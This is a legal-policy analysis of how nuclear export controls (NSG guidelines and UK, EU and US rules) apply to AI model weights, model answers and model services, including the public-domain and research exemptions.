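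A case in the British guide, in which a company lets people use controlled design software over its internal network, gives this view some support. Using the software does not need a licence, but downloading the resulting data abroad may need one if the data contains controlled technology. The authorities therefore judge the output by its contents, separately from the tool that produced it. However, the case is about design software and does not cover a tool trained on controlled documents.

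Weights could still fall within the definition even if they are called an ability, because the NSG's examples of technical assistance include "skills" and "working knowledge". An engineering degree is free of control because it is not specific to a listed item. An operator's skill in running one type of enrichment plant is specific in that way, and a model with only that skill would be hard to describe as general.

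The choice between the two views matters because the guidelines set no minimum amount of controlled information. Someone who takes a laptop abroad needs a licence for one controlled drawing, even if nothing else on it is controlled. If weights are a recording, one controlled passage could bring the whole model under control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Part 2 guidelines are less strict for hardware. A listed component can bring an unlisted machine under control if it is the machine's principal element and someone could feasibly remove it. Governments weigh the component's quantity, value and technical content. There is no such rule for a passage inside a set of weights.

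Treating weights as Trigger List technology would also put a condition on the recipient's later exports. Under Part 1, if a recipient uses transferred technology to help make a listed item and then sends that item to another country, the new recipient must give the same assurances as the first. This is manageable when a factory has bought a set of drawings for one product, but if engineers consult a model every day, nobody could say which items it had helped to make.

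Such a model might count as a "library", which the British list defines as "a collection of technical information, reference to which may enhance" the performance of relevant equipment. That definition fits a model trained on engineering documents better than "blueprint" does. However, the term appears in the UK's military list and in Category 1, but not in the nuclear Category 0. This weakly suggests that nuclear controls apply to the specific information in a collection, not to the collection itself.

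The most workable approach is to ask where the specific information came from. If a user's question does not contain the information and the model repeatedly supplies it from a document in its training data, the weights are in practice a recording of it. If the user has to supply the details, or the model works them out from general principles, the answer may be technology but the weights are better seen as an ability. No official text contains this test, but it follows the wording of the definition, because it depends on whether specific information can be found in the file, not on how capable or dangerous the model is.

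This approach would leave out some capable models. As models get better at reasoning, they can work out more details that nobody wrote down for them. A government might reasonably worry more about such a model than about one that has memorised an old manual, but the definition of technology would fit its weights less well because they would be less like a recording. Controlling models for what they can do would need a different kind of rule.

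### Technical assistance without an engineer

The guidelines' examples of technical assistance are instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services, all of which suggest help from a person. A model's developer could therefore argue that there is no assistance because no person has advised anyone.

The developer's argument is weaker than it first appears, because the definition does not require a human to give the help. Correspondence courses and recorded lectures have long provided instruction without a teacher in the room. It also doesn't matter whether a model can be a consultant. The developer is a company that offers answers to customers, often for a fee, and a company can provide a consulting service with whatever tools it likes. An engineering firm that replaced its helpdesk staff with a model would still be running a helpdesk. The argument is even harder to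 make under the British list, because its first example of technical assistance is "instructions", which a written answer can plainly contain.

A better objection is that the developer does not know what it is giving, but this would not stop the answer from being technology, because the definition has no test of knowledge. A consulting engineer knows who the client is and what the problem is, while a model may answer before any of the developer's employees has seen the question. That difference could matter a great deal to whether a court would punish the developer, since national offences often depend on what the exporter knew.

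A long session fits the definition of technical assistance better than a single answer does. Over several hours a model can find out what equipment the user has, suggest a test, interpret the result and correct its earlier advice, as a consulting engineer would. The user may have supplied the plant's drawings, but that is no defence, because the specific information is the solution the model provides, and a human consultant also works from the client's documents.

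When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer provides no continuing service and may not know they exist. It is then hard to identify who is giving assistance, unless the developer also offers support or training. Because the developer has handed over weights and usually some code, the case for control has to rest mainly on treating the weights as technical data. The case for controlling a closed model can rest on treating its answers as data and the service as assistance, even if its weights fall outside the definition.

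Under the NSG's text, it often makes no difference whether something is technical data or technical assistance, because both are technology and, according to a note, technical assistance "may involve transfer of" technical data. Under the slightly stricter British wording, information "takes" one of these two forms, so an authority would have to classify each part of a model as technical data, technical assistance or both.

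### How the four example models come out

Model C, the closed model trained on a company's unpublished plant data, meets the definition most clearly. Its developer chose the documents and knows what they are about. If they include maintenance procedures for a listed reactor component, those procedures were technology before training began, and an answer that repeats or applies them is also technology. There is also a strong case that the weights are technology if the model can reproduce the procedures. That case is much weaker if training changed little more than the model's vocabulary, though the answers would still need checking.

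Only some of the items in a nuclear plant are listed. The reactor entry covers the equipment in or directly attached to the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls the power level, and the main parts that contain or control the primary coolant. A model trained only on staff rosters and the turbine hall's maintenance records might contain no technology at all. The company could also keep the controlled documents out of the weights by leaving the model unchanged and letting it look them up in a separate database. The database would then contain the technical data, and only the answers that draw on it would need the same care.

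A foreign customer of Model C's developer may already have permission to receive some of this. Under the British Nuclear Technology Note, approval to export an item also covers the minimum technology that the same user needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it. That approval could cover an assistant limited to this technology. It might not cover the full weights, because they could also contain design or manufacturing information that the customer does not need.

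If the general models, A and B, have identical weights, those weights must be classified the same way, because the definition of technology does not depend on who holds the file. For the most part, the weights are better described as a general ability. They may contain some passages about listed items word for word, but most of that text will have come from public sources and so is probably exempt. A leaked plant manual in the training data would be a more serious problem, and a developer that collects text from the whole internet might not know it was there.

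Models A and B can also give identical answers, and a few of those answers might be specific enough to count as technology. Model B's developer supplies the answers to the user and may be providing technical assistance. A user of Model A can produce the same answers alone, and so may obtain technology that no one supplied from abroad at that moment.

Model D, trained only on published nuclear documents, is much closer in subject matter to the lists than A or B. If most of its documents concern listed plants, "directly associated" fairly describes its contents. Its weights might be a recording of technical data in the same way as Model C's, except that Model D's sources were already public. Its answers can go further than those sources, for example by combining several reports into a procedure that none of them contains. Such a procedure can be specific information required for a listed item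 even if nobody had written it before, as an engineer's fresh advice can. The decisive question for Model D is whether the procedure is exempt because all the information used to produce it was public, which is separate from whether it meets the definition.

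## Whether a model is controlled software or caught as an unlisted item

Weights that fall outside the definition of technology might be controlled software. If they are neither, a government can still require a licence because of how the customer plans to use them.

### Instructions or data

Both parts of the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines define a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" that is either already in a form a computer can execute or "convertible into" one. They define software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A file of weights on a disk is clearly fixed in a tangible medium, but it is harder to determine whether it contains instructions.

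On an ordinary reading, a model's weights do not count as software, because they are data for the program that runs the model, much as figures are data for a spreadsheet program.

The opposing argument is that the weights determine nearly everything the model does. With different weights, the same program answers questions about chemistry instead of translating Japanese. A programmer could in principle have written rules for these tasks by hand, and training produced the equivalent of those rules as numbers.

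The words "convertible into" support this argument less than they seem to. The drafters evidently had in mind source code, which programmers write and another program turns into machine instructions. Developers can pack weights and the code that runs them into a single executable file, but the instructions in that file come from the code. Packing a telephone directory with a search program in the same way would not make the directory a program.

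Some file formats complicate this because they store the list of calculations along with the weights, so the file does contain a sequence of instructions. A model's classification could then depend on the format in which its developer saved it. That would be a silly result, so a licensing officer would probably look at everything the customer receives.

Two passages in the Dual-Use List suggest that numbers which control a program's behavior are not themselves a program, though neither settles the question because the drafters were writing about industrial machinery. Some of the list's software entries cover "software" or "encryption keys/codes" that unlock the full performance of certain equipment. A key is a number, and the drafters named it separately, presumably because they doubted that "software" included it. The entry on robots also distinguishes replacing a robot's program from the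 "entry of parameters", and "parameters" is another common name for a model's weights.

Bare weights are therefore better seen as data, while a package of weights and code that a customer can install and run is software. The code alone is plainly a program, but it is the least sensitive part of the package, and free versions of it are exempt as public-domain software.

An exporter might try to avoid the controls by sending a model's code and weights separately, arguing that the code has no nuclear purpose and the weights contain no instructions. Authorities would probably not accept this, because under the guidelines exporters should not be able to defeat the controls by shipping components.

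If a model writes a working program to run a listed machine, that program is software whatever the model's own status. Anyone who sends it abroad has to check it against the lists as if a person had written it.

### What the designer intended

Most software is outside the lists because nobody made it for a listed item. Part 1 covers only software "especially designed or prepared" for the development, production or use of something on the Trigger List. Most software entries in Part 2 cover only software "specially designed" for a purpose connected with particular equipment, and some add "or modified". The guidelines define neither "especially designed or prepared" nor "specially designed", and the Zangger Committee dealt with the first mainly by listing equipment that met it.

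One Trigger List entry suggests what could count as proof of purpose. It covers pumps especially designed for a reactor's primary coolant, and a note says that these include pumps certified to a particular nuclear engineering standard. Manufacturers seek that certification deliberately, so it is evidence of what a pump is meant for. For an AI model, comparable evidence would be the choice of training data, the developer's tests, the marketing and the customer contract.

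A general model fails this test. The developers of Models A and B, the general open-weight and closed models, designed them to answer questions about almost anything, and the models' knowledge of reactors is a by-product. Reactor engineers also use spreadsheets, and no government treats a spreadsheet program as reactor software. A general model would still fail even if it did a reactor engineer's work better than any specialist program, because the test concerns the purpose of the design, not the product's ability.

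The drafters could base a control on what software can do when they wanted to. One Part 2 entry covers software "capable of controlling" certain advanced machine tools, whatever its author intended. A language model would not normally fall under this entry because it doesn't guide a cutting tool in real time, but it could write a program that guides one. That program would be listed software even if the user only wanted to make furniture.

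Another machine-tool entry excludes software that generates command codes for a machine tool but does not allow direct use of the machine to make various parts, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A model that drafts command codes for an engineer to check and load does a similar job, so even an assistant made specially for such machines might be outside that entry.

The words "prepared" and "modified" matter for models because developers often adapt existing ones. Suppose a company trains Model A further on the service records of a listed machine so that it can diagnose faults. The company has modified the model for the use of that machine, and Model A's general-purpose origin does not exempt the modified version. A developer that trains a model to refuse nuclear questions has also modified it with listed items in mind, but not for their development, production or use.

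If a foreign user does the further training, the specialised model is created abroad. The original developer exported only the general model, which did not meet the purpose test at the time.

Model C, the closed model trained on unpublished plant data, would pass the test if its developer built it to help maintain listed reactor equipment and supplied it as a working application. If the developer built it to process the plant's invoices, it would fail, although its weights could still contain controlled technology. Model D, trained only on published nuclear documents, could pass or fail. A historian's search tool and a design aid for enrichment engineers might be trained on the same documents, so the subject of the documents does not establish the model's purpose.

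The Dual-Use List's software entries are also limited to software for some industrial machines, enrichment-related equipment and test instruments. There are none for materials, and the list's contents pages show none for heavy water equipment or components of nuclear explosive devices. A model made specially to help design such a component would therefore not be listed software under Part 2. Its answers could still count as technology for the component, and the catch-all control would almost certainly apply.

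### The precedent of simulation codes

Governments have dealt for decades with programs that contain nuclear know-how. A reactor-physics code calculates how neutrons behave in a reactor core and how much power it produces. A radiation-transport code follows particles through matter, which is useful for reactor work but also for hospital equipment and radiation shielding. The user describes an object and its materials, and the program returns numbers. As with an AI model, the user can benefit from the expertise in the program without understanding it.

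Part 1 lists complete nuclear reactors, so a code written to design reactor cores is software especially designed for the development of a listed item. The contents pages of Part 2 have no entry for simulation codes. Radiation-transport codes are harder to classify because many have more than one purpose.

The best-known example is MCNP, from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The US government restricts who may have it, and users apply for a copy through a centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which screens them, even though many applicants work in fields such as medical physics. OpenMC, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does much the same kind of calculation, and anyone can download it. The two programs differ far more in how their developers release them than in what they can do, so governments have already accepted that a restricted program can have a freely available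 rival.

Particle transport codes also seem to offer a precedent for treating model weights as harmless data. A transport code is useless without tables of numbers that describe how likely a particle is to interact with each material. Governments restrict some of the codes, but national data centres freely publish general-purpose tables.

Model weights differ from the tables because they contain expertise. The tables record properties of nature, and the method of calculation is in the program. In an AI model, the program is generic, and whatever the model has learned about solving a problem is in the weights. The reasoning behind the precedent is to control the part that contains the expertise, so a government that followed it would control the weights.

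#### A model that imitates a controlled code

Engineers make a neural network that imitates a simulation code by running the code many thousands of times with different inputs and training the network to predict the results. The network contains no lines from the original program, and its answers are reliable only for cases similar to those it was trained on.

The guidelines have no rule that software inherits the status of the program used to make it, so an exporter would have to apply the purpose test again. If a company builds an imitator for designing or operating a reactor and sells it as an application, it is software especially designed for a listed item, just as the original was. If the company objects that the weights are only data, the authority can answer that weights which model one listed item are technical data, and the company would need to win both arguments.

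The purpose test in Part 1 depends on what a model is for rather than which code it imitates, as two other cases show. A hospital might use a restricted transport code to train an imitator for its radiotherapy machine. The imitator would not meet the test, although the original code's licence might limit how the hospital could use the imitator. An imitator of OpenMC built to design a commercial reactor would meet the test, even though OpenMC is free to everyone. It would then be controlled unless an exemption applied to the imitator itself.

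A general language model is not an imitator in this sense, because when asked for a reactor calculation it is more likely to write a program, or run one the user already has, than to predict the answer directly. It resembles an engineer who knows how to use the codes. A company that trained a model specifically to set up and run its reactor-design code would have a weaker defence, because it would arguably have prepared the model for developing reactors.

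### The two sets of software rules

The software rules in Part 1 are stricter than those in Part 2, and the difference is greatest for products on general sale.

| | Part 1, Trigger List | Part 2, Dual-Use List |
|---|---|---|
| Programs covered | Any especially designed or prepared for a listed item | Those in particular entries, mostly ones specially designed (in some entries, "or modified") for certain equipment |
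| Programs in the public domain | Exempt, because software follows the technology principles | Exempt |
| Programs sold at retail | No exemption | Exempt if sold without restriction and the user can install them without substantial support |
| Programs needed for an item already licensed | No general permission | The minimum needed to install, operate, maintain or repair it, without source code |

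Part 1 has only a short section on software, under which suppliers should apply "the same principles" as for technology. The exemption for public information therefore applies to software too, and the one for basic research presumably does as well. Software has no retail exemption under Part 1 because the technology rules never had one.

The retail exemption in Part 2 suits software that a customer buys in a shop and installs at home. A small model sold through an app store could qualify. A subscription to a closed model fits the exemption poorly, because the customer receives no copy to install and the developer may refuse customers from some countries. Free open weights are not sold, so their developer would have to rely on the public-domain exemption.

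The exemption matters little for a general model, which was not listed software to begin with. It matters more for a specialist product, such as an assistant modified for a listed machine tool. A vendor that sells such a product to anyone through an online shop may be able to claim the exemption. If the vendor checks its customers first, it no longer sells without restriction, so it may lose the exemption and face a heavier licensing burden.

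National lists can reduce the difference between the two parts. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) uses a code letter beneath an entry to show whether it came from the Trigger List or the Dual-Use List, and so which set of NSG rules it reflects. But the British and European Union lists have long had a general software note that applies a retail exemption to all categories, including the nuclear one, and covers electronic sales. A reactor-design assistant on open sale might therefore need a licence under the NSG's own text but not under one of these lists.

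The permission for software that accompanies a licensed item is more recent. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) includes a letter from the NSG's chair explaining that an exporter needs no additional licence for bug fixes or for software required to run or repair an item it has already exported under licence. A company licensed to export a listed inspection machine could therefore include a small fault-finding model if the customer needed it to maintain the machine.

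Updates to that model would be more difficult, because the permission for bug fixes does not cover an update that also improves the item's capability or performance, and developers usually retrain a model to improve it. The exclusion of source code is also uncertain, because the guidelines do not define the term. Weights resemble source code in that someone who has them can alter the model by training it further. A cautious authority might therefore treat them like source code, even though nobody can read them.

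### The catch-all control

The governments adopted the catch-all at their 2004 plenary in Göteborg so that each would have a national legal basis for controlling unlisted items. Under paragraph 5 of the Part 2 guidelines, they should require a licence for such items when they "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part", for a nuclear explosive activity.

Whether an unlisted item is caught does not depend on its designer's purpose or on how useful it is. An ordinary laptop or a mediocre language model would be covered if it were going to a weapons laboratory. It also matters much less whether weights are software, technology or something else. The guidelines do not define "item", but Part 2 deals with equipment, materials, software and technology, and it is hard to argue that a delivered copy of a model is none of these. It is less certain that access to a model on the developer's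 servers is covered, because the user receives no copy.

The catch-all paragraph is narrower than the rest of Part 2 in that it mentions only explosive activity. For listed items, suppliers should also refuse transfers to an "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity", such as an enrichment plant that has no obligation to accept IAEA inspections. If a company sold an unlisted model to such a plant, the guidelines would call for a licence only if there was some connection to a weapon, though an official might well infer one from the refusal of inspections.

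#### What the exporter has to know

Paragraph 5 leaves national law to specify who must know about the intended use and how certain they must be. Under the European Union's regulation, an exporter needs a licence once an authority has informed it that an unlisted item is or may be intended for a weapons use. An exporter that is itself aware of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

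Member states can add a lower threshold for requiring a licence. In a notice of national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), the Czech Republic requires a licence if the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a listed weapons use. Bulgaria's entry in the same notice refers to the conditions in the regulation. A Czech developer with evidence that a customer might intend such a use could therefore need a licence before it was sure, and before any official had contacted it.

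These rules work reasonably well for a deal with a named customer. Suppose a developer agrees to adapt a general model for a foreign institute and install it on the institute's computers. The institute says it studies industrial materials, but its requests make sense only for a weapons programme. The developer knows who the customer is, can compare the requests with the stated purpose, and can stop before delivery. The government may know more, because the guidelines encourage suppliers to tell one another when they refuse a licence under the catch-all. Any legitimate uses the institute also had for the model would not matter, because an intention "in part" is enough.

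If the government granted a licence, it could apply the conditions that Part 2 sets for listed items. These include an assurance that the customer will not use the item "or any replica thereof" in a nuclear explosive activity. The assurance would be more important and harder to check for a model than for a machine tool, because anyone can copy a file of weights in minutes without a factory. Nobody has settled whether "replica" would include a new model that the customer trained on the original's answers.

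#### A download open to everyone

A developer that posts an open-weight model has no customer whose intentions it could examine. The more sensible reading of "may be intended" connects the intention to an identifiable recipient, so a developer that knows of no such recipient would probably not need a licence under the catch-all. The broadest reading would cover every open-weight release, because one of the millions of people who can download the model may want a weapon, but it would also cover pocket calculators and chemistry textbooks.

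The case would be harder if the government warned a developer that a particular weapons programme was waiting for its next model. The developer could refuse to sell to that programme but could not exclude it from a public download, so a licence requirement based on one recipient would prevent the developer from releasing the model publicly at all. Paragraph 5 was probably not meant to do this. A government that wanted to stop the release would have a stronger basis in paragraph 8, which gives it discretion to control significant items that are not on the list.

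The warning would also have to arrive before anyone had copied the weights.

Some developers ask for a name and an employer before they allow a download. The answers give them something to check, but also knowledge that could create a duty to seek a licence. A developer that doesn't ask is less likely to have that knowledge, which creates an incentive not to ask. A "grounds for suspecting" rule weakens this incentive because a developer can have grounds for suspicion without being certain, though the rule still requires evidence about a particular person.

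The developer of a closed model has more evidence than either kind of publisher, because it can record what each customer asks. If an employee reads a conversation that is plainly about building a weapon, the company can hardly claim not to know the purpose. Whether the company knows is less clear if only an automated filter has flagged the conversation, though a company that built the filter to find such conversations would struggle to claim ignorance. If the law treats the model's answers as exports, each answer given after the company knows the purpose could need a licence, and the developer would be wise to suspend the account and contact the authorities.

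## The exemptions for public-domain information and basic research

A model's weights or answers that meet the definition of technology can still be exempt from control. Under both parts of the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, technology controls do not apply to information "in the public domain" or to "basic scientific research".

The public-domain exemption applies to both technology and software, provided that people can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". An ordinary textbook qualifies even though its readers may not copy it, because copyright does not count as a restriction. The basic research exemption covers experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed toward a specific practical aim or objective".

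### National versions

Governments word these exemptions differently in their own laws. The United States has two versions, one in the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations and one in the Energy Department's Part 810 rules.

| Rules | Published information | Research |
|---|---|---|
| NSG, both parts | Made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" | Basic research with no primary practical aim |
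| EU list | Same wording | Same wording |
| UK law | "Available without restriction upon further dissemination" | Same wording |
| US Export Administration Regulations | "Published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination | Fundamental research, basic or applied, that the researchers intend to publish |
| US Part 810 | "Generally accessible, without restriction, to the public", or technology already published or prepared for publication | Fundamental research, basic or applied |

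The European Union follows the NSG closely on technology but not on software, which could matter for packaged models. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019), which sets out the full control list, includes a General Software Note that exempts software in Categories 1 to 9 if it is in the public domain or on open retail sale. Nuclear items, in Category 0, have a separate Nuclear Software Note, which exempts only the minimum software a customer needs to install, run or repair an item already exported under licence. Earlier versions of the general note also covered the nuclear category.

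Under the 2019 wording, an AI assistant made specially for designing reactors would be controlled software in Europe even if its developer gave it away, although the NSG guidelines would exempt it. Taken literally, the note would also require a licence to share a free reactor-design code written in Europe, so the omission may be an oversight. It has lasted, however, as the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists no change in November 2025 to the general notes or to either exemption's definition.

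The EU's technology note for Categories 1 to 9 also exempts the minimum information needed for a patent application, but the nuclear note does not. A European inventor of a reactor component might therefore need a licence to file a patent application abroad. Part 810 is more permissive, because it treats technology in a US patent application as publicly available if the applicant is also allowed to file it abroad.

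The UK government gives the fullest official explanation of "in the public domain". Technology must be freely available, for instance in a book, on a website or at an exhibition. It does not qualify if people must get it from a supplier who controls the supply, or if access requires a password or membership of an institute. It also does not qualify if it has a government security classification, or if someone released it in breach of a statutory prohibition.

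The American rules are more permissive than the British ones about work that has not yet been published. Part 810, in the May 2025 copy on CustomsMobile, excludes technology that "has been prepared for publication". Under the Export Administration Regulations, an author may send a manuscript to a foreign editor or reviewer if the author intends the information to become public on acceptance. Under the British rules, an intention to publish does not make information public, so the author would need a licence to send the same manuscript abroad if it contained controlled technology.

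An export that qualifies for either exemption may still be restricted. Both exemptions are in the notes to the lists, but the catch-all control is in the body of the Part 2 guidelines, so someone who delivers published weights to a known weapons laboratory may still need a licence. Secrecy law also still applies. In the United States, publication alone does not remove the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions on weapon design data.

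### What open-weight licences restrict

Most developers of open-weight models attach a licence, which sets conditions for using and copying the weights. Under the NSG's definition of "in the public domain", only conditions on passing the information to others matter.

| Condition | What it restricts | Likely effect on the public-domain exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the copyright notice with each copy | The form of the copy | None |
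| No use for weapons or in the nuclear industry | Use | None under the NSG's wording |
| Impose the same use limits on later recipients | The terms of dissemination | Uncertain |
| No copies to certain countries or groups | Dissemination | Probably lost |
| No redistribution at all | Dissemination | Lost, unless the ban comes only from copyright |
| The developer approves each download | Access | Lost on the British reading |

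The simplest case is a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the weights as long as they keep the required notices. Weights on a public website under such a licence meet the public-domain definition as well as a published book does.

Other licences limit what people may do with the model. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, have barred use in the nuclear industry. A licensee may not use the model to help run a reactor but may still give the file to a friend abroad. Because the condition restricts use and not dissemination, the weights should remain in the public domain. The condition is therefore irrelevant to nuclear export control, since a licensing officer would have no reason to consider it and a weapons programme would ignore it.

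Many of these licences also require anyone who shares the weights to impose the same limits on recipients. This is probably not a restriction on dissemination, since everyone in the world may still receive a copy, but an official could call it one because nobody may share the file on other terms. The developer's position is weaker under Part 810's definition of publicly available information, in which the words "without restriction" are not tied to dissemination. There, the developer would do better to rely on the separate category of technology that is "already published".

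A ban on certain recipients is more serious. A licence that forbids people to send the weights to listed countries directly limits dissemination, and the developer may lose the exemption. Developers who add country bans as a precaution can therefore have a weaker claim to the exemption than developers who add none. Some bans are narrower, such as the one in Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which withheld rights from people and companies based in the European Union but mainly concerned who could use the models.

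A licence that forbids all redistribution may still pass the public-domain test if the ban rests only on copyright. The British definition ignores restrictions "arising solely from copyright", so a textbook can qualify even though it forbids copying. But a developer's ban on sharing model weights usually rests on a contract as well, because users accept the terms before they download. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training process rather than a human author produced the numbers. If it doesn't, the ban rests on contract alone and the copyright rule does not apply.

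A ban on sharing weights also differs from copyright in practice. Copyright protects a textbook's wording, so a reader may still explain its contents to anyone. The ban keeps the file, and whatever information it holds, with the people who have already downloaded it. They could pass on individual answers, but these would reveal only a small part of that information.

#### Downloads that require approval

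Some developers require people to fill in a form and wait for approval before downloading a model. A person who must wait for the developer's decision is obtaining the weights from what the British government calls "a supplier who controls the supply", so the weights would not be in the public domain. The case is less clear if everyone who gives a name is approved automatically, which is closer to a bookshop taking customers' details, but a strict official could still treat the password as a restriction. Charging money should not matter by itself, since people also pay for books, and the Export Administration Regulations accept subscriptions that are open to anyone.

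A developer who requires users to get approval before downloading model weights could still argue that the weights are in the public domain, because the NSG's definition mentions only "further dissemination" and not access to the first copy. If the weights have a permissive licence, any approved user may repost them for everyone. The argument becomes much stronger once someone has done so, because anyone can then download the weights from another site without the developer's approval.

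### Release as a route out of control

Suppose the developer of Model C, which contains unpublished maintenance procedures for a listed reactor component, posts the model's weights on a public website under a permissive licence. Did the developer need an export licence, or did the release itself exempt the procedures by putting them in the public domain?

The NSG exempts information that "has been made available", but its definition does not specify who must have released it, when, or with what authority. An owner who publishes its own know-how has plainly made it available, but "has been" suggests that the information must be public before the exporter relies on the exemption.

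The British guide contains evidence for both views. In one example, a company that makes night-vision sights for small arms has put the user manual on its public website. A foreign army asks for 200 printed copies, and the company can send them without a licence. The guide does not mention whether the company had permission to put the manual online. This suggests that a company can make its own technology public, although the example is about an export after publication. Elsewhere, the UK government describes the exemption as covering technology "already in the public domain".

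The stricter reading fits the European definition of an export better. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's guidance for research organisations, counts making technology available electronically to people outside the EU as exporting. Model C's developer would therefore export controlled technology by uploading it, and the exemption would protect only those who shared the file later. A publisher could sell a printed book at home first and then send copies abroad as public information, but a website usually reaches both audiences at once, so the technology is not public before it is exported. Dutch courts faced a related problem in a dispute over a paper on influenza.

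Under the British rule on unlawful releases, technology that someone publishes "in contravention of a statutory prohibition" is not in the public domain. This could make the argument circular if the prohibition is export control itself, because the technology is exempt only if its publication was lawful, which in turn depends on whether the technology is exempt. The guide gives the example of classified material, which it says probably remains under restrictions. That reason does not fit an unclassified plant manual, which may be under no restriction once its owner has released it.

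An American developer has a better case. Part 810 excludes technology "prepared for publication", so the exemption applies even before the material is published. The developer would have to show that it intended to publish the material and had the right to do so. If the plant's operator supplied its procedures under a confidentiality agreement, publishing them in breach of that agreement would not remove the operator's restrictions. A developer in doubt can ask the Energy Department, which normally answers within 30 days, though in general only a written interpretation from its General Counsel binds the department.

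This matters much less for Model A, the general open-weight model, because most of its training text was public long before the release and so qualifies even under the strict reading. Only a confidential document that the developer collected by accident would be a problem.

An unlawful release creates a separate problem, because thousands of people may then hold the weights, and most of them will not know that the release was unlawful. Treating each of them as an exporter of controlled technology whenever they share the file would be harsh and impossible to enforce. A government could more sensibly penalise the original release and treat the information as public from then on. In *Examining intangible controls*, a report for King's College London, Stewart (2016) recommended laws against deliberately putting controlled information in the public domain to evade export controls, where the person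 acted wilfully or negligently. The recommendation implies that existing law did not reliably cover such releases.

### Closed models trained on public texts

If Model D's developer keeps the weights and sells access, the model itself is not in the public domain, but its answers may be. The exemption applies to information however it reaches someone, which is why the night-vision company could send printed copies of an online manual. If Model D repeats a procedure from a freely available report, the procedure is still public information, even though the user had to log in and pay for the answer.

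The same reasoning applies to the weights. If they record the contents of published reports, anyone can already obtain that information, so sending the weights to a foreign data centre should not require a technology licence. If they instead encode a general ability to solve problems, they are less likely to count as technology at all. The remaining difficult case is information specific to a listed item that the model learned by combining its sources but that appears in none of them.

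"Public texts" also has to mean texts that are legally in the public domain, not just those a web crawler could find. A leaked document may be easy to download but still classified. A technical report from a members-only library does not qualify under the British reading. Developers that keep a list of their sources and design the model to cite them will find it much easier to show that an answer was exempt. Otherwise, they would have to search the published literature after each doubtful answer.

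Selling subscriptions to anyone does not make a model's answers public, although a developer might argue that it does because anyone can subscribe and ask the same question. The service is available to everyone, but an answer does not exist until a customer asks for it, and then only that customer has it. Similarly, a consulting firm that accepts all customers does not thereby publish its advice. The developer's argument is also difficult to reconcile with the British rule on controlled supply, because the developer decides who may have an account.

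The argument is stronger when the closed service runs weights that are also free to download, because anyone could get much the same answer without the company. If the question is simple and the model answers it reliably, it is reasonable to treat the information as publicly available. This is less reasonable if the answer depended on an expert's sequence of questions or on drawings the customer supplied, because publishing weights does not publish everything a skilled person could eventually get out of them.

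### Collecting, correcting and completing public pieces

The guidelines contain no rule on whether a combination of public facts is itself public. The status of an answer that draws on many documents therefore depends on what the model did with them.

Merely collecting public information probably does not remove it from the exemption. A list of ten facts from ten freely available reports contains only information that was already public. The list may save a weapons programme months of reading, but the exemption depends on availability, not convenience. Translating or summarising a public report should also leave its contents public.

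Secrecy law has an explicit rule for controlling combinations of information. The US executive order on classified information lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification. The NSG's lists contain no similar rule, so an official who wanted to control a mere collection would have to read one into them.

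Choosing between public sources can add information that collecting them does not. Suppose five papers give different methods for making a listed component, and a model's output identifies the third as the only one that works. If no published review makes the same comparison, the output contains new and specific information, even though all five methods are public. An experienced engineer's reading list can be valuable for the same reason.

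A model goes beyond its sources more clearly when it corrects them. If every published version of a procedure has the same wrong figure and the model supplies the right one, nobody has made the right figure available, so it falls outside the exemption even though the other 99 per cent of the answer is public. The same applies if the model supplies a step that every published version omits. One correction could make a useless procedure work, so the small new part may matter most for control.

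An AI model may add only a trivial step to public information, such as converting units or putting published numbers into a published formula. Strictly, the result is not public if nobody has published it, but it would be absurd for a licensing system to treat routine arithmetic as new technology. Patent law deals with a comparable problem by asking what would be obvious to a skilled person. Export rules have no such test, and officials would need something like it for AI models because almost every answer contains some small step that appears in no document.

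The public-domain exemption applies least well to long sessions of help. An engineer who reads a public manual aloud to a client passes on public information. If the engineer uses the manual to diagnose a fault in the client's reactor pump, the diagnosis is new information and counts as technical assistance, even if every principle behind it is in a textbook. A model that does the same work should be treated the same way. So Model D's training data could be exempt and its weights largely exempt, while some of its answers are controlled.

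The problem of assembled information mainly affects closed services, because the developer of an open-weight model does not supply the answers that users generate by running the model themselves. It also affects the open-weight developer if the new information was already specific and retrievable in the weights when the developer released them.

Public availability can still help a developer whose model's answer falls outside the exemption. When the US Energy Department decides whether to grant a specific authorisation under Part 810, it must consider whether comparable technology is available from other sources. A developer might therefore need permission for an assembled answer that adds little to the published literature, but have a good chance of getting it.

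### Basic scientific research

The research exemption is less useful to AI developers than its name suggests. The UK government's examples of basic research are studies of how metals conduct electricity at low temperatures, which reveal the metals' electronic structure, and studies of the electromagnetic properties of composite surfaces. The words "principally" and "primarily" allow scientists to hope for an eventual use, but a specific use cannot be the main aim.

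Stewart criticised this definition as relatively vague and found that organisations applied it inconsistently. Officials obstruct harmless collaboration if they interpret it narrowly, but a broad interpretation means researchers can export technology that helps weapons programmes. The report's case studies included projects between British universities and Indian nuclear institutions, and an evaluation of nuclear fuel in Norway for the Brazilian navy.

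As a remedy, Stewart suggested setting the limit of the basic-research exemption by technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed in the 1970s. At level 1, researchers have observed basic principles. At level 2 they form a concept for an application, at level 3 they show that it can work, and at level 4 they validate it in a laboratory. Level 9 is a finished system in successful operation. Stewart favoured ending the exemption at around level 4 or 5, or perhaps level 3 for technologies such as nuclear weapons that have only one use.

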